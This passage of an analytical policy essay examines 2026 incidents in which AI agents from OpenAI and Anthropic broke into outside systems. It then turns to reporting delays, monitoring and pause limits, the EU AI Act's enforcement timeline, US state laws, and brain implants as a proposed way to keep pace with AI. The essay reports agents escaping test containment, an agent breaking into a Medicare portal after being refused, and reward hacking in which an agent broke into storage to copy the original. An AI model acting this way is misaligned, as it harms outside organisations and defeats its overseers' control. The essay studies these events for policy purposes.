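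The delay was therefore 83 days. The figure of 84 comes from combining the American date for the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date for the email. OpenAI sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard after nine days, and the public on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

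On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Jose and Thomas note that Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems.

Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' accusation was about executives.

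| Incident | Agents acted | Developer knew | Developer told the victim or the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | from April | — | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | earlier in 2026 | weeks before disclosure, according to staff | by 7 September | at least several weeks |

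Anthropic's delay is counted up to its public announcement, so it may be too long if the company privately warned the three organisations earlier. As a group, though, these cases probably make detection look faster than it is, because they leave out incidents that nobody has noticed yet, whose delays are still growing.

The intrusion at Hugging Face was noticed the quickest. Hugging Face caught it itself, published what it knew, and had evidence to compare when OpenAI called. Services Australia noticed nothing and heard about its case only after OpenAI had searched its own old records.

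### Why the same delay costs more as agents multiply

The number of actions agents take before anyone responds is roughly the rate at which they act multiplied by the delay. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of them to 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. The agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A security team that checked its logs once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

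OpenAI has since set itself much shorter limits. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the pace of 11 July, agents would take about 320 actions in that hour. A pause within an hour would have been quick enough to stop the attack well before it spread across Hugging Face.

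Ten times as many agents could take 3,200 actions in the same hour. That would not necessarily make an attack ten times faster, because some steps have to wait for others. But if each agent worked ten times faster, the 13 hours would shrink to less than 80 minutes, and an hour's delay would use up most of that time. OpenAI seems to expect this, since its eventual goal is for severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no human involved. People would then set the rules for stopping agents but would no longer decide each case.

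People also take longer to work out what the agents did when there are more agents. One person spending ten seconds on each message would need nearly five working weeks to read everything the 1,200 agents posted. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do much of their analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They also used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

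Hugging Face also relied on AI, which let it finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. Defenders can therefore keep up with fast agents to some extent, but they have to prepare suitable tools in advance and trust the results.

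### Was it ordinary negligence?

These incidents could also be read as the result of careless testing, with little connection to the pace of AI. OpenAI gave highly persistent agents impossible tasks, disabled safeguards, left its best monitors off and restarted the tests two days after finding a serious compromise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. Anthropic's three breaches also happened in misconfigured tests.

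OpenAI's later experiments support the view that much of the danger came from how it had set up the test. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases.

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped and spread across the early internet. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should consider enforcing their existing laws before writing new ones. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies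 say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI could still have been careless without intending harm.

The Medicare breach is harder to explain as a bad hacking test, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. Its task was to research medical spending. When the portal rejected its requests, the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", in Albanese's words. It lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so OpenAI may still have been careless. But if an agent may break into a website to finish some research, more careful hacking tests are not enough to deal with the risk.

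OpenAI also found that the behaviour had grown during training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Over one training run that helped produce the main model behind the attack, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often. A stronger sandbox would contain such a model but would not remove the tendency. Agents had already got past one set of repairs within two days of the rebuild.

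Outsiders can't yet say how much of this OpenAI has fixed. Wijk and colleagues did not assess its safeguards or planned repairs because these were outside the agreed scope. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including whether a developer's remedies address the root causes, could take weeks or months. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last we get. Many people agree that it was a major warning shot, and OpenAI uses the same phrase. The claim that it might be the last is a guess, though the incidents do suggest that companies can miss quite clear warnings.

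Negligence explains the length of the delays better than it explains what the agents did. Staff saw the message board in May and received an alert in June, and a more careful company would probably have stopped the tests then. But even careful engineers have to close gaps before a more capable model finds them, and then do it again for the next model. OpenAI paused some of its training to catch up, which suggests that it could not make the repairs safely at its normal pace.

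Better engineering would also do little to shorten the delay between detecting a breach and reporting it. In the Medicare case, 29 of the 83 days passed after OpenAI had recorded the breach, and the warning then took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. After the wiki story, OpenAI said that the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. A legal deadline for reporting could have cut most of those 29 days, even without better monitoring.

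## The European AI Act and the speed of lawmaking

A legal deadline for reporting would have helped in the Medicare case only if lawmakers had set one in time. The European Union proposed its AI Act early, in April 2021, but it could not fine a developer of general-purpose models under the Act until August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### From proposal to postponement

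The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by the use their makers intended. It banned a few uses, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and set strict requirements, including human oversight, for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or running a safety function in a lift.

This scheme had no obvious place for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released nineteen months later, because the model behind it had no single intended use. It could write a poem or rank job applicants. The European Parliament and the member states' governments, which had to agree on the text, added a chapter on general-purpose models before they reached a deal in December 2023. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content. According to the European Commission, providers of models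 that pose "systemic risks" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among these risks.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but most of it applied later. The European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) sets out the original timetable, and its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changes it.

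| Step | Date set in 2024 | Date now | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act in force | 1 August 2024 | same | 39 |
| Bans on the most harmful uses | 2 February 2025 | same | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | same | 51 |
| Power to fine their providers | 2 August 2026 | same | 63 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
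| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

For a year, model providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. It could neither investigate providers nor order them to change anything (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (EduVerse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*).

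The EU postponed the high-risk duties because preparations were late. Companies were waiting for technical standards on how to meet them, and many member states had not set up the authorities that would check compliance. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports, and it became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. So the EU can change its AI law in about eight months when a deadline is near. The later dates also exempt more systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from most of them until its maker significantly changes its design.

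### The first enforcement steps

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and order corrections. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Office began with requests for information, the usual step before formal proceedings. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be wrong, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć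 nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and about twenty had to answer questions about copyright and training data.

The Commission's tone hardened in September, when spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a recall is the harshest measure in the Act and that the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents.

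In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies then had to report every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

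Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings, though these may not start before January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. On 23 November, more than four months after the Hugging Face attack, its panel of independent experts was still deciding the scope of its first work on loss of control.

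It's also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts the companies' tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites a Commission official who said the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the escapes instead as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

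The official's reading seems sensible as policy, since an attack harms its victims whether or not the developer has started selling the agent. But it would let the Commission act only after an agent escaped, even if a company was running tens of thousands of them in a badly sealed test. The Hugging Face attack also took place in July, when the Commission could not yet fine anyone, and OpenAI's lawyers would presumably point this out.

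### Sixty-four times the task length

If time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic calculates, they increase 64-fold in the 24 months between the Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement against model providers. If the best model could finish a one-hour task in August 2024, its successor could finish a 64-hour task, or eight working days, by the time the Commission could fine its developer. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the increase is about 11-fold. At the four-month rate, the sixteen-month postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems allows four more doublings, a factor of 16.

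The Act mostly imposes duties, so these numbers are less damning than they would be if it listed what models may and may not do. Most of such a list would be out of date before anyone enforced it. A provider has to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of its model whether the model can work alone for an hour or for eight days. Employers have a similar duty to keep a workplace safe, which lawmakers don't have to rewrite for each new machine. The AI Office could ask about agents that attack other companies even though nobody drafted the Act with them in mind.

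Some parts of the Act do become outdated. It presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. By the measure Cunningham and colleagues use, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every nine months, so it falls to roughly a sixth over the same 24 months. A developer that needed exactly 10²⁵ operations in August 2024 could build an equally able model two years later with about 1.6 × 10²⁴, well under the threshold.

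Checking also takes more work, even if the wording of the duty stays the same. An evaluator can watch a one-hour agent from start to finish several times a day, but watching a 64-hour agent takes eight working days (assuming it works at human speed), and there are many more ways for it to go wrong. Virkkunen has said that evaluating advanced models is getting harder and takes expertise and time. The AI Office has limited amounts of both. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 of its staff work on AI safety, or about four for each company that received the safety questions. A factor of 64 therefore greatly overstates how outdated the law is, but it may be a fair warning about the workload.

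### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call the difficulty of keeping law up to date with technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) that laws tend to assume technology stands still, and that the institutions that could update them (legislatures, agencies and courts) have become slower. The AI Act had both problems, since its first draft assumed that each system had a fixed purpose and its standards arrived late.

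Legislating earlier has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to steer, but we don't know which way to steer it because its harms haven't appeared. By the time they have, firms and customers depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

Amodei uses this dilemma to explain why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was clear that AI might become dangerous but not how, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy. Under a fixed list of requirements, he says, a company could easily devote 95 per cent of its compliance effort to items that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. Amending a law may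 take years, longer than rewriting a company policy. Transparency is also cheaper for a company than most other kinds of regulation.

The AI Act's history partly supports him, because the 2021 drafters missed general-purpose models. But it also suggests that slow lawmaking can be useful. If the EU had passed the proposal within a year, the Act would have had no chapter on these models, and lawmakers would have had to amend it to add one.

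### Writing a law that can change

The drafters knew about these problems and tried several ways around them, mainly by stating duties in terms that don't depend on a particular technology. This has worked fairly well for general-purpose models and much less well for high-risk systems. A duty to be "accurate" or "robust" applies to any machine, but a company that makes hiring software needs to know how accurate its software must be and how to measure that. Neutral wording leaves those questions to the people who write the standards, and their delay in turn delayed the law.

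The EU used a code of practice to fill in the details for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months, with comments from companies and civil society, and finished in July 2025, just before the duties began. The European Commission notes that the code already requires companies to consider a model's autonomy and its use as an agent. Including these requirements a year before the Hugging Face incident showed good foresight.

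However, the code has little legal force. A company may comply with the Act in some other way, and signing the code does not create a presumption that it has complied. In the Omnibus, the European Union removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal act, partly because they have "limited legal effect". OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code when their agents broke into other organisations.

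Lawmakers also let the Commission amend some technical parts of the Act by itself, including the computing threshold, through "delegated acts". Parliament and the member states have three months to object to each change, and can extend this to six, so even this faster route can take longer than one doubling of the time horizon. Designating a particular model can be quicker. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains, the panel can alert the Commission to a model by simple majority, and the Commission can then designate it as a systemic risk. This could catch an efficient model that stays under the threshold. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so the panel has little record to judge yet.

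Finally, review clauses in the Act require the Commission to re-examine parts of it at set intervals, including the list of banned uses. The Omnibus added to this list AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and this ban applied from 2 December 2026. The EU can therefore respond quickly to a new harm when it is visible and hardly anyone defends it. Loss of control during a company's own research is harder to see, and companies have good lawyers to help them oppose new rules.

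### California, New York and Illinois

American states have moved faster than the EU, largely by requiring less. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds audits. Anthropic supported all three laws.

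OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia about a breach it had already recorded, but a 72-hour reporting deadline would not have made much difference to the agency. Such a deadline starts only if the incident meets the law's definition. California's definition covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt when an agent read statistics about medical spending. The report would also have gone to the state, not to the Australian agency. Laws of this kind do give governments better information about developers.

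### How much time do institutions have?

By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He writes that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act, and that even the recent willingness to regulate is at least a year behind. He wants rules like those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough.

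The proposal is much stronger than the state laws, but its main check comes at release, which is too late for an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's demands for strong security and prompt incident reports would help somewhat more in such cases.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions have more time than this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the slow process in which organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. On this view, AI affects society mainly when people put it to use, which they can do only as fast as they can change how they work. Electricity also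 counts as a normal technology in this sense, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

They support this with a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, yet it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Business data from the following year also fit their view. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms that used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025. At that rate the share doubles about every sixteen or seventeen months, roughly four times as long as the time horizon takes to double. The Bureau has since broadened its question, so later, higher figures aren't comparable. Amodei himself gives some evidence of slow adoption. He complains that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and AI that designs better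 drugs will still have to wait for the trials unless regulators change the rules.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the postponement of the high-risk duties is tolerable. Employers, banks and hospitals change slowly, so a delay of a year or so does less harm there than a comparison with time horizons implies. The delay still harms people whom a bad hiring program rejects in the meantime.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much weaker for the companies that build AI. In about fifteen months, Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it. AI companies have few of the habits and old buildings that slowed the factories, and they have strong reasons to adopt their own products quickly. Their tests can also harm outsiders before any customer has adopted anything. The damage from the Hugging Face attack was limited, and ordinary security measures stopped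 it within days, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for making society more resilient rather than restricting AI itself. But a regulator who waits for AI to spread through the economy will act too late on what happens inside these companies, and the EU still has to settle whether its research exemption lets it look inside them before something escapes.

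## Brain implants as a way to keep up with AI

Institutions are hard to speed up, so some people in the AI industry want to speed up humans instead. They argue that people exchange information with machines slowly because it has to pass through eyes, fingers and voices, and that a direct link between brain and computer would remove that limit, letting people keep up with AI and stay relevant, or even in charge. More than 30 people now have an implant from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, so we can check at least the first part of this argument against results.

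### What the advocates want from a merger

Musk's version is mostly about speed. In 2019, according to Daily Maverick, he said that people beat computers at fewer intellectual tasks every year, and that computers would soon surpass us "in every single way". He proposes raising the number of bits per second passing between a brain and a computer. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.) After Neuralink's second operation, he predicted that its patients would exceed the world record for this rate "by orders of magnitude in the years to come", according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

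In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman worries more about conflict than about speed. He argues that if two species both want to be dominant, they will fight, so we should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, humans may turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. He thinks a merger is probably our best case, and that it could happen without surgery, for example if we all became close friends with a chatbot.

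This argument has a flaw, because joining some people to some AI systems doesn't prevent anyone from building another AI with no human attached, which could then compete with the joined ones. To rule that out, developers everywhere would have to agree not to build one. Altman ends by calling for worldwide coordination, but he also writes that the process "probably cannot be stopped". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) observes that people who want to go beyond human limits often describe this as a contest, and almost always also as inevitable.

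Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, a start-up that develops brain-computer interfaces. In January 2026, OpenAI, which he runs, joined the start-up's first funding round, which was worth about $252 million according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says he is a founder "in a personal capacity" and promises interfaces with "much higher bandwidth", an aim similar to Musk's.

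Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and longtime Google researcher, expects most of our thinking to move out of the brain. He told Qualcomm (2012) that by 2045 we would be unable to follow the pace of change unless we enhanced our intelligence with AI, and that the non-biological part of us would become a billion times greater than the biological part. He bases such forecasts on the growth of computing. Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* plots 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century and shows that computer speed for the same money doubled every three years at first, and later every year. But growth in computing speed doesn't help us predict how quickly surgeons can implant chips or how well brains can use them. Kurzweil also sees merging as good in itself. When he became an adviser to Subsense, another interface company, he said, "The whole point of humans is to go to greater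 frontiers" (International Business Times, *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*).

Saturnin Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock* (2026) turns the idea into a theory of control. He uses "the bandwidth problem" to mean that AI is becoming more capable while people still direct, understand and govern it through keyboards and screens. He distinguishes "alignment-by-control", which constrains the machine from outside, from "alignment-by-integration", which connects human values and intentions to the machine directly. He thinks that control can work for the next few years but only integration will last, and that people have a short time to set the terms of integration.

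### How a brain-computer interface works

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, and an electrode close to a neuron can detect them. In many paralysed people, the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs voluntary movement, still produces the signals for moving a hand, but they no longer reach the muscles. An implant sends these signals to a computer instead.

Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic from Arizona, became Neuralink's first patient in January 2024, as Ashlee Vance describes in *The Merge*, a magazine article with the same title as Altman's essay. A surgeon removed a circle of bone from Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. The threads hang from a device the size of a small coin, which sends their signals wirelessly to a computer.

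The computer must then decode the pulses. Typically, the patient tries to move his hand along with a cursor on a screen while software records which neurons fire, and a model learns which patterns go with which movements. The model then turns new patterns into cursor movements. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's published results, reports that after a few minutes participants stop thinking about their hand and the cursor goes where they want. To type, some link ten letters to ten imagined fingers.

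A decoder always guesses to some extent. OpenAI expects future interfaces to include AI that can "interpret intent" and cope with "limited and noisy signals". Such AI would make the devices more useful, but the more it fills in, the harder it is to tell which words the user meant and which the model supplied.

Sending information into the brain is much harder, and electrodes are a long way from putting a paragraph into someone's mind. They can stimulate neurons with small charges, but Takashi Kozai (2026), in *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, compares this to putting a charge on the wires that run to every office in a building, so that everyone notices a message but nobody knows what it means. A person with electrodes in the hand area of the brain may feel buzzing from one, tapping from the next and cooling from a third. Electrodes in the visual area produce spots of light that don't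 form a picture.

Companies are trying several ways of reaching the neurons:

| Approach | Company | How it works | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the brain | Neuralink, Paradromics | A surgeon opens the skull and places electrodes among the neurons | Neuralink has more than 30 participants |
| Electrodes in a blood vessel | Synchron | A doctor guides electrodes through a vein to a vessel beside the motor cortex | Human trials |
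| Ultrasound | Merge Labs | Molecules connect with the neurons, and ultrasound carries information in and out | Early research |
| Nanoparticles | Subsense | The user inhales particles, and a headset with magnetic coils uses them to read or stimulate neurons | Tests in mice |

Electrodes in the brain get the clearest signal because they can pick up single neurons. Synchron avoids open-skull surgery by placing its electrodes in a blood vessel, but there they sit farther from the neurons and behind the vessel wall. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims that its implant carries information orders of magnitude faster than systems like Synchron's. Ultrasound reaches deep into the brain, but researchers mostly use it to follow blood flow, which changes a second or more after neurons fire. AiNews reports in *OpenAI Invests in Merge Labs to Advance Brain Computer Interfaces* that Merge Labs hopes to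 connect with neurons more directly, through molecules. Subsense hopes to begin human trials as soon as 2027, and the headset it displayed when it announced Kurzweil's appointment was a non-working mock-up.

### What patients can do now

Neuralink had implanted its device in 12 people by September 2025, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Musk* (2025), in 21 by late January 2026, and in more than 30 by November. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that seven of them had their operations in London in the last three months of 2025. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the company start a trial called LINK, which may enrol people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Neuralink calls LINK the first pivotal trial of an implantable interface in the US. A pivotal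 trial is a late-stage study that can support a request for approval. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has not approved the implant and that the device doesn't cure paralysis.

Patients with brain implants control cursors much better than they used to. In a Stanford study from 2017, three volunteers reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. An able-bodied person with a mouse typically manages 8 to 10, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one, Nick, passed 10 within his first week. He has also fed himself with a robotic arm.

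Typing and speech are harder to compare, because a decoder can usually gain speed by making more mistakes. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a system that guesses which keys a paralysed person is trying to press. One user wrote 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong, and a second, who had ALS and could not speak, was slower. Neuralink claims speeds of up to 40 words a minute, but Tesla Mag gives no error rate for that speed. In 2023 researchers at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS at 62 words a minute, but got about one word in four wrong. In its own speech trial, Neuralink is aiming for a conversational speed of 140 words a minute.

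A healthy person who wanted to keep up with AI for a whole career would also need an implant that worked for decades. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain slipped out of place after the operation, which left only 10 to 15 per cent of his electrodes working. Neuralink then changed its methods, and in the second patient 39 per cent worked. The company reports a better signal in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh and no serious harm from the device in anyone, but nobody has had one for three years yet.

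In all these cases, the implant restored an ability that illness or injury had taken away. Before the operation, Arbaugh used a computer by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth, so the implant helped him a great deal. Vance writes that other people talk to AI through chat windows while Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain". That seems overstated, because although the decoder uses AI, Arbaugh opens a chatbot with his cursor and gets the same one as everyone else.

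RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) finds that no interface on the market has yet robustly taken anyone beyond normal human abilities in real conditions, despite marketing claims. Neuralink's trials enrol people with severe paralysis or similar conditions, so they can't show what an implant would do for a healthy engineer. According to Sacra, Musk said in October 2025 that recipients would soon beat most people at fast-reaction video games. He may well be right, since an implant can detect the intention to click before the signal travels down the arm. That would be a real enhancement, but saving a few hundredths of a second per click would not help anyone understand an AI's research.

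### Ten bits per second

The bandwidth argument assumes that the hands, eyes and voice hold the mind back. Zheng and Meister (2024) give reasons to doubt this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They reviewed about a century of earlier studies and found that people act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, speaking, memorising digits or solving a Rubik's cube (Caltech Magazine, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*). Meister told The Transmitter that one can think of this as the number of yes-or-no decisions a person makes in a second.

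Their simplest example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, she presses ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit of information, so she types about 10 bits per second. How hard she hits the keys doesn't count because it doesn't change the text.

The senses take in far more information than a person acts on. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* goes through Zheng and Meister's estimate for a single eye, in which 6 million colour-sensitive cells each put out about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. A person therefore acts on roughly one bit in every 100 million received. If the brain already discards nearly everything the eyes send it, it's not obvious that a faster connection would help.

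Even Paradromics, a brain implant company, concludes that the estimate of 10 bits per second seems to undermine stories of transcendence in which input and output hold people back. It calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second (14 groups of joints with 10 positions each, checked 10 times a second), so the body can express far more than 10 bits per second. Paradromics says that its implant can transfer over 200 bits per second, but this is a benchmark of the device, and to use that capacity a person would still have to think of 200 bits' worth of things to say each second.

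Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second has drawn objections. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including these would give a vastly higher rate. But for conscious tasks, which matter more for supervising AI, he found their argument "pretty airtight". Measurements of speech vary with what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second for the sounds and 13 for the words. Even 39 would seriously limit anyone hoping to improve on 10 by orders of magnitude.

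*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) raises a better objection, that all existing estimates come from people who used a natural body and a fixed interface, so they don't prove that a brain with a different outlet would be just as slow. The paper still suggests that a faster interface won't speed up how quickly people form their next thought nearly as much. It cites Zheng and Meister's half-joking prediction that typing through a future Neuralink with a huge number of channels may be about as fast as a phone call.

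Brain implant trials will eventually test whether the hands or thought itself limits how fast people can communicate with computers. If the hands are the limit, implant users should go far beyond the 8 to 10 bits per second of an ordinary mouse user, rather than level off near that rate. So far they have barely passed it, which fits the pessimistic view that thought is the limit but could also reflect early hardware.

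### Reading a 10,000-word report

Suppose an AI agent has written a 10,000-word report on its experiments, and a research director must decide whether to continue the project. She reads 250 words a minute, so the report takes her 40 minutes. If she then thinks for 15 minutes and types a 200-word answer in 5, the whole job takes an hour.

The report has about 50,000 characters, or 50,000 bits at one bit each, so by reading it in 40 minutes she takes in about 21 bits per second. A link carrying a million bits per second could deliver it in a twentieth of a second, but her laptop already opens the file almost instantly. She spends the 40 minutes following the argument, going back to a table and wondering whether the experiment measured the right thing, and faster delivery wouldn't shorten any of that.

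An implant that instantly turned her finished thoughts into text would save the 5 minutes of typing, so the job would take 55 minutes and she would work about 1.09 times as fast. Direct input might also save the time her eyes spend moving across the page. If that were a quarter of her reading time, a generous guess, both savings together would cut the job to 45 minutes and she would work 1.33 times as fast.

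That is useful, but it doesn't let her keep up with the agents. If they send her six reports an hour, she can handle one in six without an implant. If they double their output, she can handle only one in nine, even with the better implant. An AI summary would save her far more time without surgery, but she would have to trust it, as the many people who think with AI every day already do.

Kurzweil and Pugnet could answer that the implant would eventually speed up the thinking too. Pugnet expects interfaces to widen the bandwidth "ultimately of the mind itself". If software joined to her brain could understand the report in a second, the 40 minutes would disappear. But it's unclear what she would then contribute. If the non-biological part of her were a billion times greater than the rest, as Kurzweil predicts, nearly all of the decision would come from the machine. She would be in charge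 only if the machine did what she wanted, and people would still have to solve the alignment problem to make sure it did.

### From bandwidth to control

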